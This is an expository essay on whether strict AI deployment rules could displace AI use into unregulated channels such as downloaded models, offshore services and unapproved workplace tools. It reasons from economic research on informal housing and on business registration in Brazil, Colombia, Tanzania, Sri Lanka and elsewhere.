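# Can strict AI deployment rules push use into unregulated channels?

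## What counts as informal AI use, and why would anyone choose it?

Economists call activity informal when it takes place outside the laws and regulations written for it. Examples include a workshop that never registered with the tax office, an employee without a contract, and a house on land to which nobody holds a title. In most low- and middle-income countries, the informal sector accounts for 30–70% of GDP and 20–80% of the labour force, according to *Informality*, a review of the research by Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues (2025). Much of this activity, such as sewing, driving, building and lending, would be legal if the people doing it had the right papers. An old and contested explanation for why they don't is that the papers cost too much to get.

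Governments have begun to write comparable rules for artificial intelligence. From the end of 2027, a company in the European Union that wants to use AI to rank job applicants or score borrowers will need a system backed by risk management, quality control and a formal assessment. The worry is that some people will avoid the costs of compliance but keep using AI, by downloading a model and running it themselves, subscribing to a service abroad, or using a chatbot at work without telling anyone. If enough people do this, a strict rule could leave more AI use hidden from the authorities than a mild one would. How likely that is, and how much hidden use would cancel the rule's benefits, are largely empirical questions, and housing, labour and credit have much longer records to draw on.

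AI differs from those fields in that a lot of AI use outside the rules breaks no law.

### Formal and informal channels

A formal channel is activity that follows the rules meant for it and that authorities can see. An informal channel is the same activity where the rules do not cover it or people ignore them. This definition is wider than the usual one in development economics, where Ulyssea and colleagues count as informal only the firms and workers who fail to comply with the relevant law. The wider definition suits AI because a rule protects people only in the uses it covers. If a recruiter switches from a supervised system to one that no rule covers, applicants lose the protection even if the switch is legal.

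Displacement occurs when a rule causes activity to move from a formal to an informal channel. The displacement rate is the share of previously formal activity that moves in this way. Suppose 100 firms use a regulated AI service before a new rule arrives. A year later, 80 still use it, 12 have switched to an unregulated tool because of the rule, 3 have switched to one because it was cheaper and would have done so anyway, and 5 have stopped using AI for the task. The displacement rate is 12%. The five firms that stopped do not count, and their stopping may be what the rule was meant to achieve. The three that switched because of price do not count either, though in real data they are hard to distinguish from the twelve. Finance scholars call a closely related effect the boundary problem, in which a rule that constrains the firms it covers tends to shift business to those just outside its scope.

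### Open-weight, offshore and unsanctioned use

AI law usually separates the provider, who develops or supplies a system, from the deployer, who puts it to use. Hosted models, which users reach through an operator's servers, are the easiest to regulate because the operator can monitor use and withdraw access. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, relies on this control in its recitals (the explanatory preamble). Under the recitals, a provider that keeps "effective control" through a platform or web interface could include tracking and reporting misuse among its safeguards. For other systems, including open-source releases, the expected corrective measures depend on how the provider released the system.

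Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without the developer, who cannot monitor or recall the copies. Using such a model is often lawful, and the EU's AI Act gives some open-source releases lighter duties. But the legal status depends on the use as much as on the model. A company that builds an applicant-ranking system on a downloaded model is the deployer of a high-risk system, and probably also its provider, because it built the system. Similarly, the EU's new ban on nonconsensual AI-made sexual images of real people forbids deployers to make them with any system, including a lawful one not designed for that purpose.

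Offshore use means using an AI service from a jurisdiction that does not apply the user's home rules, but the home rules often still apply legally. The law firm Cooley notes that the AI Act applies globally to companies that place AI on the EU market, so a firm in Singapore that sells a hiring tool to a Dutch employer has the same duties as a firm in Rotterdam. If it ignores them, it is in breach, though regulators will find it harder to reach. By contrast, a multinational avoids the rules lawfully if it screens applicants for its Singapore office in Singapore, with a tool it could not use in Amsterdam.

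Unsanctioned use, or shadow AI, means using AI tools at work without the employer's approval. For example, an analyst might paste client files into a personal chatbot account to get a quick summary. The tool may be a hosted model that meets every legal requirement, but using it this way breaks the employer's policy and may also put the employer in breach of confidentiality or data-protection law. Public regulation contributes indirectly when employers who fear liability restrict the approved tools and staff use unapproved ones instead.

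| Legal status | Example | What the user risks |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | A student runs a downloaded model on a task that no AI rule covers | Nothing |
| Lawful avoidance | A multinational keeps a hiring tool, and the hiring, in a country without AI duties | Nothing, until the law changes |
| Breach of law | An employer ranks applicants with a system that skipped a mandatory assessment | Fines, or an order to withdraw the system |
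| Breach of an employer's policy | An analyst summarises client files in a personal chatbot account | Discipline or dismissal |

### The rules as of December 2026

Anyone looking for strict deployment rules to flee from will find fewer than the public debate suggests. The most demanding ones have not started.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which come in two groups. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, which the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Annex III duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect a week before that date, moved them to 2 December 2027. The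 Annex I duties now begin on 2 August 2028.

The European Union says it delayed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national oversight authorities were not ready in time, and it concedes in the recitals that this made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Some of that burden came from not knowing how to fulfil the duties, and that part, unlike the burden of the duties themselves, does nothing for safety. Under the amendments, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A company can therefore lawfully avoid the duties by launching early or leaving an old system as it is.

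Other parts of the Act already apply, including the rules on prohibited practices and staff AI literacy, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes, though the Omnibus has softened the literacy duty to a requirement to take supportive measures. The ban on sexual-image systems took effect on 2 December 2026. The EU's AI Office can impose penalty payments on the operators it supervises of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of continued non-compliance. But no European company has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so any attempt to avoid them so far can only be in anticipation.

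China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, issued in 2023, already require a provider to file with the authorities if its service has "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a company that uses a model only internally. Services complete a national filing, while applications that call a filed model register with local regulators. By the end of 2025 the regulator had counted 748 filed services, 446 of them filed that year, and 435 registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). January and February 2026 added 48 services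 and 46 applications, and March and April added 72 and 49, according to a later Digital Policy Alert entry, bringing the totals to 868 services and 530 applications. A filing requirement can therefore coexist with a fast-growing formal channel, but these counts don't show how many services never filed.

In the United States, practice has diverged from the official text. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones qualify. Under the order, nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,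 or permitting requirement".

Within days the government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, in what the Brennan Center (2026) called a chaotic ban. Later that month, under government pressure, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models at first only to organisations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals, though this is a forecast and not yet evidence of displacement. The administration finalised its framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". In mid-October the text was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions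 About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed which models it covers as an open question. These measures fall on providers, but they delay or block access for users, and in June foreign customers could not use the formal channel at any price.

### Complying, going informal or stopping

People facing a costly rule have three options, and a simple comparison captures the choice among them. Compliance is the best option if the value of the formal channel, minus the cost of complying, is at least as large as the value of the informal channel minus the expected penalty, and is also above zero. In symbols, with formal value *F*, compliance cost *C*, informal value *I*, chance of detection *p* and penalty *P*, the user

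- complies if *F* − *C* ≥ *I* − *pP* and *F* − *C* > 0;
- goes informal if *I* − *pP* is above zero and greater than *F* − *C*;
- stops if neither amount is above zero.

This is a simplified version of the entry decision in *Firms, Informality and Welfare* (Ulyssea, 2013), which models how Brazilian firms choose whether to register.

Suppose a company wants AI for some task. A compliant system is worth 100 to it, and compliance costs 30. An unapproved alternative is worth only 80, because it comes without support and the company cannot show it to clients. The company estimates a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of 150, so the expected penalty is 15. Complying yields 70 (100 − 30) and going informal yields 65 (80 − 15), so the company complies.

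| Situation | Formal: value minus cost | Informal: value minus expected penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 30, detection 10% | 100 − 30 = 70 | 80 − 15 = 65 | Comply |
| Cost 40, detection 10% | 100 − 40 = 60 | 80 − 15 = 65 | Go informal |
| Cost 40, detection 20% | 100 − 40 = 60 | 80 − 30 = 50 | Comply |
| Cost 110, detection 60% | 100 − 110 = −10 | 80 − 90 = −10 | Stop |

The company leaves the formal channel when the cost rises from 30 to 40, and returns when the chance of detection doubles. With a 10% chance of detection, the turning point is a cost of 35. At a cost of 40, it is a detection chance of about 13%. A company that valued the compliant system at 150 would have stayed in the formal channel in all of the first three rows, so the number of users a rule displaces depends on how many are close to the point of switching. The company that leaves ends up with 65, only 5 less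 than it had before. The people the rule was meant to protect may lose much more, but the company's calculation doesn't include their loss.

The legal differences among the AI cases matter here because a company expects no penalty if its alternative is exempt or lawfully avoids the rule. At a compliance cost of 30, the comparison becomes 70 against 80, and the company leaves the formal channel even before the rules are tightened. Doubling the number of inspectors would not change this. Only a compliance cost of 20 or less, a better formal product or a wider rule would keep the company. Off-the-books labour is not a close parallel, because the employer is nearly always breaking a law that inspectors could in principle enforce.

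Unsanctioned use also complicates the decision to comply, because the benefits and risks fall to different people. An analyst who uses an unapproved tool saves an hour and risks a reprimand, while the employer carries the legal exposure. For the analyst, complying may mean waiting three weeks for the IT department to approve a tool, rather than paying an assessment fee.

Compliance cost also has two components: the entry cost of becoming compliant and the recurring cost of staying compliant. Suppose the entry cost is 200 and the recurring cost is 10 for each task the company gives the system. A company with ten tasks pays 20 plus 10, or 30 per task, and complies as before. A company with five tasks pays 40 plus 10, which leaves it 50 per task in the formal channel, compared with 65 outside. The smaller company therefore leaves the formal channel, although it faces the same rule and uses the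 same technology. If the entry cost fell to 100, it would return.

In Ulyssea's full model, hiding gets more expensive as a firm grows, because larger firms are more visible. The estimates for Brazil imply that informality adds about 24% to the wage bill of a firm with one worker and about 95% for a firm with four. This is one reason informal firms there are so small. In the 2003 data they averaged 1.3 workers, compared with 10.8 for firms on the official register of formal employers. Size may be less of a constraint on informal AI use. A downloaded model can handle ten applications or ten thousand on a company's own machines, and what an outsider could notice (complaints, or staff who talk) need not increase at the same rate.

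The other feature is uncertainty, because firms in the model pay to enter before they learn how productive they will be. AI adopters face similar uncertainty, since a clinic seldom knows whether a triage tool will help until it has tried it. If most of the compliance cost comes before the trial, trying the tool informally looks attractive. Successful experiments may not then move into the formal channel, as Ulyssea cites evidence that only a small fraction of informal firms formalise after they have started.

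The comparison leaves out motives other than money. Many companies comply because it is the law or because a client insists. Such a motive can be subtracted from the value of informal use. If the company would give up 10 to obey the law, then at a cost of 40 it compares 60 with 55 and complies after all. People also misjudge their chances of getting caught, and they choose based on what they believe those chances to be.

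### Whole operations and parts of operations

Real firms also mix formal and informal activity. Economists speak of the extensive margin when the whole operation is informal, as with an unregistered firm, and of the intensive margin when part of a formal operation is informal, as with a registered firm that has some workers off the books.

The intensive margin, where registered firms hire workers off the books, is large but easy to overlook. In Brazilian survey data for 2003 that Ulyssea tabulated, 52.5% of informal workers worked in firms with eleven or more employees. Firms of that size are very rarely unregistered, so many informal workers must work for formal firms. In the model, registered firms hire informally because a few workers off the books are hard to detect, but each additional one adds more risk than the last. A firm hires informally until the risk from the next worker would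 cost more than the payroll tax, and then hires formally.

An example of informal AI use on the extensive margin would be a start-up that sells exam-grading software to European schools after 2027 without meeting any of the high-risk duties. An example on the intensive margin would be a bank whose credit model has passed its assessment but whose loan officers use personal chatbot accounts to help judge borderline applications. If AI follows the same pattern as labour, companies will put their large, visible systems through the compliance process and leave smaller uses out of it.

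*Firms, Informality, and Development* (Ulyssea, 2018), the published version of the Brazilian study, found that the informality of firms and the informality of workers need not move in the same direction when policy changes. In the 2013 version's simulations, cutting the cost of registration greatly reduced the share of informal firms but barely reduced the share of informal workers, because the newly registered firms were less productive ones that kept much of their staff off the books. A regulator that tries to measure displacement by counting registered AI systems could likewise see the count rise while staff use of unapproved tools stays the same.

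### Three views of who goes informal

Economists have long disagreed about what sort of people informal operators are, and what they expect a tougher rule to do depends on which view they hold. Ulyssea and colleagues set out three views, which differ on who would move into the formal sector if the extra cost of entering it were abolished but the recurring costs stayed the same.

One view, which goes back to the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, holds that informal operators are capable people whom entry costs keep out. If those costs were abolished, they would register and do better as a result. An AI equivalent is a four-person company with a sound applicant-screening tool that could meet the continuing duties but cannot afford the initial assessment. Like the company with five tasks in the example, it would compare 90 with 65 and comply gladly if there were no entry cost. On this view,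 a rule that raises entry costs displaces good tools along with bad ones, and extra inspections mostly punish people who wanted to comply. Open-source developers may be a current example, though the barrier for them is access rather than a fee. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left them out when it previewed its framework, and developers cannot easily prepare for a review whose terms they have not read. The framework is voluntary on paper, though, so a developer who releases a model without it breaks no rule.

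In the literature, the "parasite view" is the idea that informal operators could survive in the formal sector but stay out because informality is more profitable. Free registration would not bring them in. An example would be a mid-sized lender that could afford an assessed credit model but runs an unassessed one because the margin is higher. The company in the second row of the table also fits this view if all 40 of its costs are recurring. Higher compliance costs enlarge this group by drawing in firms that used to comply. Better enforcement shrinks it, and the firms that return continue the same activity under the rules.

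On the survival view, informal operators earn too little to bear the cost of formality under any realistic scheme. Take a one-person recruitment agency that ranks applicants with a free chatbot. A compliant system might be worth 30 a year to the agency but cost 40, while the chatbot is worth 25 and carries an expected penalty of 15. The agency gains 10 from the chatbot, so it keeps using it. Raising the compliance cost to 60 changes nothing, because the agency was never going to pay it. Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected penalty to 30, so the agency would lose 5 and stops. Development economists count it as a harm when an informal operator has to stop, since it takes a livelihood from someone poor. The harm is less clear with AI, because if the chatbot was ranking people badly, legislators may have wanted the agency to stop using it.

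The views are compatible because an informal sector can include all three kinds of operator at once. In the published estimates for Brazil, the de Soto group is the smallest, at 9.3% of informal firms, compared with 41.9% for the parasite group and 48.8% for the survival group. The mix among AI users may differ. Ulyssea and colleagues point out that enforcers cannot really tell a firm that could afford to comply from one that could not. This problem seems likely to carry over to AI, where the inspection that brings the lender back under the rules would also close the one-person agency.

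## Do demanding housing standards produce informal housing?

Housing standards often set a minimum size for legal plots. Brazil's federal land subdivision law of 1979 set the minimum at 125 m² and required developers to give up 35% of their land for streets, green areas and public facilities (Avila, *Land subdivision legislation in Brazil*, 2016). A developer therefore needs about 192 m² of raw land for each legal plot (125 ÷ 0.65). Many municipalities set stricter standards. Where the local minimum is 300 m², the developer needs about 462 m².

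These standards create a price floor for legal plots. Suppose raw land costs 20 per square metre, and roads and drains add 10 per square metre of plot. The cheapest legal plot then costs about 5,100 under a 125 m² minimum and about 12,200 under a 300 m² minimum. The stricter rule prices out of the legal market only households whose budgets fall between those two prices, such as one with 8,000 to spend. A household with 15,000 can still buy legally, and one with 4,000 already couldn't under the looser rule.

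Some families below the floor buy a small plot from a developer who ignored the law, and others occupy land and build without a permit. *Urban Housing Informality* (Biderman, Smolka and Sant'Anna, 2008) reports that plots under 50 m² are not uncommon. Developers also have reasons to go informal. Under the 1979 law they must finish the roads and drains before they sell any plots, so they can't use early sales to pay for later stages. Approval and registration can take more than five years, a delay that protects nobody. Developers face nearly all of these burdens before they can sell legally. Avila argues that small and medium developers probably responded by subdividing land informally.

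The standards do protect people. Biderman and colleagues point out that houses built too close together can be damp, dark and unsafe, and that without building standards a developer can sell an inexperienced buyer a dangerous house or a plot with no services. A family that buys informally loses these protections, and so do its neighbours.

### When Brazilian cities added rules

Brazilian municipalities adopted land-use and building rules at different times, many in the 1990s, and some had adopted none by 2000. Biderman and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate how the rules affected informal housing in more than 2,000 municipalities. They compared the change in informal housing in municipalities that adopted new rules with the change in those that did not. They attributed the difference to the rules, assuming that informal housing would otherwise have changed similarly in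 both groups. They counted a home as informal if its owner told the census that they did not own the land under it.

Untitled housing was already becoming rarer, and the rules are estimated to have slowed its decline. In the simulation, 14% of a city's housing is untitled in 1991. Without new rules, the share falls to 12% by 1996. An otherwise identical city that adopts rules in 1991 takes two to ten years longer to reach 12%, and the delay is longer in more heavily regulated cities.

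A delay of up to ten years amounts to a modest difference in housing. If the share falls steadily, the regulated city still has 12.6–13.3% of its housing untitled in 1996, about 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points more than the unregulated one. The effect on new homes would be larger, because most existing homes were there before the rules. Avila reports that the number of urban households in Brazil grew by about 3.8% a year between 1980 and 2000. At that rate, homes added over five years make up about 17% of the total. If the whole difference came from them, the rules moved roughly 3–8% of new homes into the untitled market.

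These estimates are imprecise. Biderman and colleagues say their confidence levels are always above 81%, whereas economists usually look for 90% or 95%. One check gave the expected result, as the estimated effect was smaller in municipalities that adopted rules close to 2000, where the rules had had less time to influence what people built.

The type of rule also mattered. In *Regulation and informal settlements in Brazil*, the paper behind the article, Biderman found that zoning and parcelling rules (which govern how owners divide land into plots) had a large effect on informal housing, while building codes and urban boundaries had little or none. This fits the price-floor explanation, because parcelling rules determine how much land a family has to buy. But the study may miss the effect of building codes because it measures informality by land title. If a family buys a titled plot and then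 builds an illegal extra storey, the study still counts its home as formal, so it doesn't detect informality on the intensive margin.

Avila's study used the censuses of 1980, 1991 and 2000 for 628 of Brazil's larger urban areas. Areas that passed their own subdivision law in the 1980s had about 83% more homes with insecure tenure than other areas, after controlling for poverty and employment. The gap fell to about 38% after also controlling for urban growth, property values and lack of sewerage.

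If plot size were the cause, areas with minimums above 125 m² should have had more insecure homes than areas that kept to the federal standard. They did at first, but with all the controls the two groups were almost the same (38% and 41% more insecure homes than areas without a law). Avila suggests that the stricter municipalities may also have had better housing policies. The controls may also have removed part of the effect, since strict rules are supposed to cause informality by raising property values. Or councils may have passed subdivision laws because informal settlements were already spreading, in which case the causation runs the other way.

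Procedures may matter more than lot sizes in some places. *Regulation and Informality* (García Tavera, 2025) reviews work on Argentina by Goytia and Pasquini, who found that minimum lot sizes and building rules had no effect on informality, but that it rose where zoning and project approval were more burdensome.

### When cities relaxed them

Smaller minimum plots do not always reduce informal housing. Lall, Wang and da Mata (2006), in *Do Urban Land Regulations Influence Slum Formation*, found that formal housing supply increased in Brazilian cities that had set minimum plot sizes below the federal 125 m², but population grew faster, and slums grew too.

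For example, suppose a city has 10,000 slum residents. It lowers its minimum plot size, and developers build legal homes for another 5,000 people. The cheaper plots also attract 8,000 newcomers. Even if every new home is occupied, the slum population rises to 13,000. The reform still gave 5,000 people legal homes, and some of the newcomers may have left worse housing elsewhere, which a comparison of cities doesn't capture. A nationwide cut in the minimum plot size might have a different result, because no single city would stand out as cheap.

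The evidence for this reversal is thin, though. *Determinantes da Favelização nas Cidades Brasileiras* (Da Mata 2007), a thesis that applies a similar analysis to 123 urban areas, estimates that a low minimum plot size raised the slum share by about 0.16 percentage points over a decade. About 6% of city residents lived in slums in 2000. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the same tables give little support to the migration explanation, since they show no clear effect of the low minimum on either formal housing or population. The thesis also has data on the rules for 1999 only, so the estimate could instead reflect cities lowering their minimum in response to growing slums.

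Findings on zoning also conflict. Lall and colleagues found that general zoning reduced slum formation, while Biderman found that it increased informality. In da Mata's thesis, zoning was associated with faster growth in formal housing and population but had no detectable effect on slums.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counted. Da Mata used the official Brazilian definition of a slum, a cluster of more than 50 homes on illegally occupied land, either laid out haphazardly or lacking public services. A family with an unregistered plot in a small subdivision would count as informal in Biderman's study but not in da Mata's. A lower minimum plot size could therefore reduce untitled housing while increasing official slums. Counts can also differ greatly by source. Da Mata cites a 1993 survey that found 1.9 million slum residents in São Paulo and an official count three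 years later that found 748,000.

Da Mata later reached a more favourable view of looser rules. The International Growth Centre's *Making the most of urban land* (2017) reports an estimate Da Mata presented at a conference that year, that relaxing land-use rules by 10% would reduce informal settlement in São Paulo by 15%. Achieving the same reduction through property tax would require halving the tax on formal households. Cavalcanti, Da Mata and Santos (2019), in *On the Determinants of Slum Formation*, likewise conclude that lower barriers to formal housing could greatly slow the growth of slums. Their results come from policy simulations, and nobody has measured a 15% fall after São Paulo actually made this change.

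A 2016 zoning reform in São Paulo raised the average floor space allowed on a plot by 36%. In *Estimating the Economic Value of Zoning Reform* (2024), Anagol, Ferreira and Rexer estimate that the reform will eventually add 1.9% to the housing stock and lower prices by 0.5%, with more of the gains going to richer and college-educated families. The reform allowed more floor space rather than smaller plots, so it doesn't directly test the 15% figure. But a 0.5% fall in prices would let very few more poor families afford a legal home.

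### Displacement within and between cities

A housing rule can appear to reduce informal housing in one district because it has pushed that housing into another. Souza (2009), in *The Effect of Land Use Regulation on Housing Price and Informality*, studied 13 municipalities in and around Curitiba, in southern Brazil. Requirements for larger plots, deeper front setbacks and wider frontages all raised the price of formal housing. Where formal prices were higher, there was less informal housing in the same area but more in neighbouring and more distant ones. Souza attributes this to expensive districts keeping informal settlements out and pushing them towards the outskirts. The data come from a single point in time, around 2000, so they can't show whether families moved.

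The same problem can make looser rules look better than they are. In a chapter written with Héctor Posada, García Tavera compared city blocks on either side of the border between Medellín and Bello in Colombia, which form one continuous urban area. Bello loosened its rules in 2009, removing most height limits, and Medellín tightened its own in 2014. In the 2018 census, housing conditions typical of informal settlements were less common on Bello's side. The difference was concentrated at the outer edge of the two cities. For 2005, García Tavera and Posada found no significant difference in the places where they had enough data.

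This design avoids many of the differences between cities that complicate the Brazilian studies, because the blocks on each side are close together. It can't show that fewer families live informally. García Tavera thinks developers took over land that informal settlers had been using, and that the settlers moved elsewhere. Bello's reform encouraged more expensive projects, which those settlers probably couldn't afford. The 2018 census also doesn't directly record irregular tenure, so the study measures overcrowding, poor construction and missing services.

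García Tavera also examined planning reforms across Colombia and found that looser rules led to more authorised housing, but mainly in small satellite cities. The increase came only after about five to eight years, so an early evaluation would have missed most of the benefit.

A fall in risky AI uses on supervised services could likewise be partly displacement to places the regulator doesn't measure.

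### Planners' choice of plot sizes in Dar es Salaam

Planners can also lay out plots that are too large. In the early 2000s, the Tanzanian government created more than 36,000 residential plots on the edges of Dar es Salaam under "20,000 Plots", a project studied in *Economics of Greenfield Urban Planning* (Henderson, Libano-Monteiro and colleagues, 2025). The legal minimum plot size was 400 m² at the time and later fell to 300 m². In Philadelphia, the minimum was about 30 m² at a similar stage of economic development, according to the International Growth Centre. Henderson and colleagues trace Tanzania's large plots partly to planning standards that survived from British colonial rule.

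Land in the project sold for about twice as much as unplanned plots of the same size nearby, which the paper attributes to secure property rights and better road access. But at double the price per square metre, a family that could afford 200 m² of unplanned land could afford only 100 m² in the project, a quarter of the legal minimum.

The authors tested whether the plots were too large by comparing land on opposite sides of the same road where plot sizes differed. A 1% larger plot sold for about 0.5% less per square metre. At that rate, two 600 m² plots are worth about 41% more than one 1,200 m² plot. Owners would therefore gain by splitting their plots, but formal boundaries are difficult and expensive to change.

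An owner would gain from splitting a plot, but landowners as a group could lose. In one simulation, dividing a single medium plot in two adds $1,968 to its value. The extra supply slightly lowers prices across the project, which reduces land values by $2,816. On net, total land values fall by $848, yet overall welfare rises by $2,189 because buyers pay less and one more household gets a formal plot. A government or developer that wants to maximise land values therefore has a reason to keep plots large, even when smaller ones would do more good.

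Henderson and colleagues then simulated different plans for the same land. The plan that was best for overall welfare had 37% more plots than the government created. These plots were 27% smaller on average, and their owners' median income was 20% lower. The plan that maximised land values had 16% fewer plots than the real project. The real project was closer to this plan than to the one that was best for welfare.

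The study doesn't show how many families the large plots pushed into informal housing. It gives two other reasons why the project largely excluded the poor. The government needed to repay a loan quickly, so successful applicants had to start paying within 14 days and finish within 60. Many early buyers then resold their plots at much higher prices. Smaller plots would have been more affordable, but a poor family would still have struggled to meet the payment deadline. About 80% of the city's buildings stand on unplanned land, far more than a change in one project could account for.

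### Poverty, tenure law and missing services

Regulation is probably not the main cause of informal housing. Cavalcanti and colleagues attribute much of São Paulo's slum growth between 1980 and 2000 to migration from the countryside and changes in income distribution. Poverty, too, is only part of the explanation. Among the fifth of Brazilian municipalities that reduced poverty the most over nine years, Biderman and colleagues found that untitled housing fell drastically in 23%, but informality grew at the fastest pace in the country in 24%.

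Changes in the law can also alter the figures without anyone building or moving. Brazil's 1988 Constitution let occupants of uncontested urban land claim it after 5 years instead of 25. Biderman and colleagues say this contributed to the fall in untitled housing in the 1990s. The change applied nationwide, so comparing municipalities removes much of its influence, though not all of it if some had more long-standing occupants than others.

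Missing services are harder to separate from regulation. Until 1988, the law barred Brazilian municipalities from providing services on irregularly occupied land, although some did so anyway. Avila cites Feler and Henderson, who argue that some cities withheld water and sewers from informal areas to discourage poor migrants. A city with that aim might also set a high minimum plot size. Comparing it with a more welcoming city could then overstate the plot rule's effect on informality, because the lack of services also contributed, or hide an effect, because both policies kept poor people away.

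Credit is another complication. Brazil's National Housing Bank, the main source of public housing finance, collapsed in 1986. The number of homes financed each year fell from about 262,000 to 122,000, according to Avila. The subdivision laws of the 1980s therefore applied to families who could once have bought a minimum-size plot with a loan but no longer could. The same plot rule may have displaced far fewer people when loans were available.

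Attempts to help slum residents can also increase slum housing. Alves (2018), in *Determinants of Slum Formation*, compared Brazilian municipalities where a centre-left, pro-poor party narrowly won or lost the local election. Municipalities where it won had more slum upgrading and a larger share of slum housing. Simulations by Cavalcanti and colleagues suggest this may be because more people want to live in a slum when a city improves its infrastructure without doing anything else.

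Stricter enforcement can keep people out of a city altogether. In a theoretical model in García Tavera's thesis, it makes informal housing more costly, so some people who would have lived informally in the city never move there, and the city ends up smaller. Official figures would show less informal housing, but the people who stayed away would not have gained legal homes.

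## Do costly business and labour rules push work off the books?

Most housing studies compare cities that chose their own rules, so it is hard to separate the effect of a rule from a city's reasons for adopting it. Research on business registration can separate the two more easily, because several governments have let researchers choose at random which informal firms get free registration, a cash payment or a visit from an inspector.

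Most of these trials test de Soto's view that entry costs keep firms informal. De Soto's team tried to register a small, fictitious clothing workshop in Peru to count the steps and fees involved. Governments acted on his view, and by 2009 three-quarters of countries had made it easier to register a business at least once in five years, according to *A Helping Hand or the Long Arm of the Law?* (de Andrade, Bruhn and McKenzie, 2013). If de Soto is right about most informal firms, free registration should lead them to register.

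### Free registration and paid registration

In a trial in Sri Lanka, explaining the registration process to informal firms and refunding the direct costs did not increase registration (de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff, 2013, *The Demand for, and Consequences of, Formalization among Informal Firms*). Other firms were offered cash on top of the information and refund. An offer of half a month to a month of the median firm's profit led about a fifth of firms to register, and an offer of two months' profit led about half to do so.

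A firm that turns down free registration but accepts it with two months' profit must expect being formal to cost something, such as tax. The expected cost can't be very large, because a single payment is enough to outweigh it. The most common reason firms didn't register was a problem with land ownership, which cash does little to solve. Informal housing may therefore keep some businesses informal.

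Trials elsewhere mostly had similar results. Ulyssea and colleagues report that information about registration had little effect in Bangladesh. In Benin, information and personal help did raise registration, but apparently because the staff who gave the advice were unusually good. When the researchers repeated the exercise without those staff, it had no effect.

Lima is an exception. De Andrade and colleagues note that about a quarter of the firms that received information and a refund there took out a municipal licence. The licence was separate from tax registration, so a firm could get one without much continuing cost. Entry costs seem to matter more when entering brings few further obligations.

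This evidence does not show that raising entry costs is harmless. The trials tested whether informal firms register when the cost falls, not whether a higher cost leads firms to operate informally. Registered firms have already paid the entry cost, so they have no reason to go informal if newcomers must pay more. A higher entry cost could lead people who are about to start a business to do so informally, but the trials left them out. When countries simplified registration, much of the increase in formal firms came from new businesses, and some of their founders might otherwise have started informally. Unlike higher entry costs, higher recurring costs can also push firms that already comply into informality.

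### Brazil's programme for very small firms

Brazil changed both kinds of cost for millions of people. In July 2009 it launched a scheme for business owners with at most one employee. The scheme made registering a firm free and online, when it had previously taken about 120 days and cost around US$770. Rocha, Ulyssea and Rachter (2018), in *Do lower taxes reduce informality?*, compared eligible industries with ineligible ones and found that this phase had no detectable effect on formalisation.

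In April 2011 the government roughly halved the scheme's monthly payment. The share of people running a small formal business then rose by 0.58 percentage points from a base of 5%, or about 11% in relative terms. The obvious reading is that people respond to recurring costs but not to entry costs.

The first phase also changed taxes, however, so its results don't isolate the effect of entry costs. It replaced a tax of about 4% of revenue with a flat payment of about R$52 a month. The flat payment was lower only for owners with monthly revenue above R$1,300 (52 ÷ 0.04), which was about the top quarter. Most of the others could register for free but would pay more tax than under the old system.

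Rocha and colleagues therefore looked separately at the top quarter, whose taxes stayed about the same or fell slightly. They found no significant effect either, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range from a fall of about 7 percentage points in the registration rate to a rise of about 11. The later tax cut raised registration in the same group by about 6 points, so free registration could have worked just as well without the study detecting it.

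Nearly all of the tax cut's effect came from higher earners. The effect peaked in the sixth month and was gone by the eleventh. A year after the cut, the government was still collecting about 20% less from these small businesses than before.

A newer study is more favourable to the scheme. *Formalizing microentrepreneurs through targeted tax systems* (Farias and Hsu Rocha, 2026) used the national business registry and found that the scheme significantly increased the number of formal firms. It treats the cuts in entry and recurring costs as one package, so it can't separate their effects. Differences in data may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Rocha and colleagues counted firms using employment records, which may miss owners who work alone, and they followed individual owners for at most 14 months after the tax cut.

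Registration also gave owners access to maternity benefits, disability insurance and pensions, according to VoxDev's *Does making formality less costly actually pay off?* (2026), which summarises the study. Their earnings didn't rise, and the scheme added 2.56 reais in social security spending for every real it collected. The government was in effect paying people to operate formally, as the researchers did in Sri Lanka.

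A count of new firms can also exaggerate the fall in informality. *Employees or Entrepreneurs?* (Alvarez, 2023) suggests that some employers used the scheme to hire workers as one-person firms and avoid labour taxes. The registry would record a new formal business each time, although the worker might have lost a formal job. Rocha and colleagues looked for employees moving into self-employment after the 2011 tax cut and found no sign of it.

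### Information, free registration and inspections in Belo Horizonte

De Soto's view also implies that ignorance keeps firms informal. In the survey by de Andrade and colleagues, owners in Belo Horizonte knew very little about registration. On average, they thought it took 51 days and cost about R$1,300, when it took 7 to 9 days and cost R$236. They guessed a tax rate of 22%, when it was 4% to 8%. About 72% of the city's businesses were informal, even though the state had already combined municipal, state and federal registration into one process.

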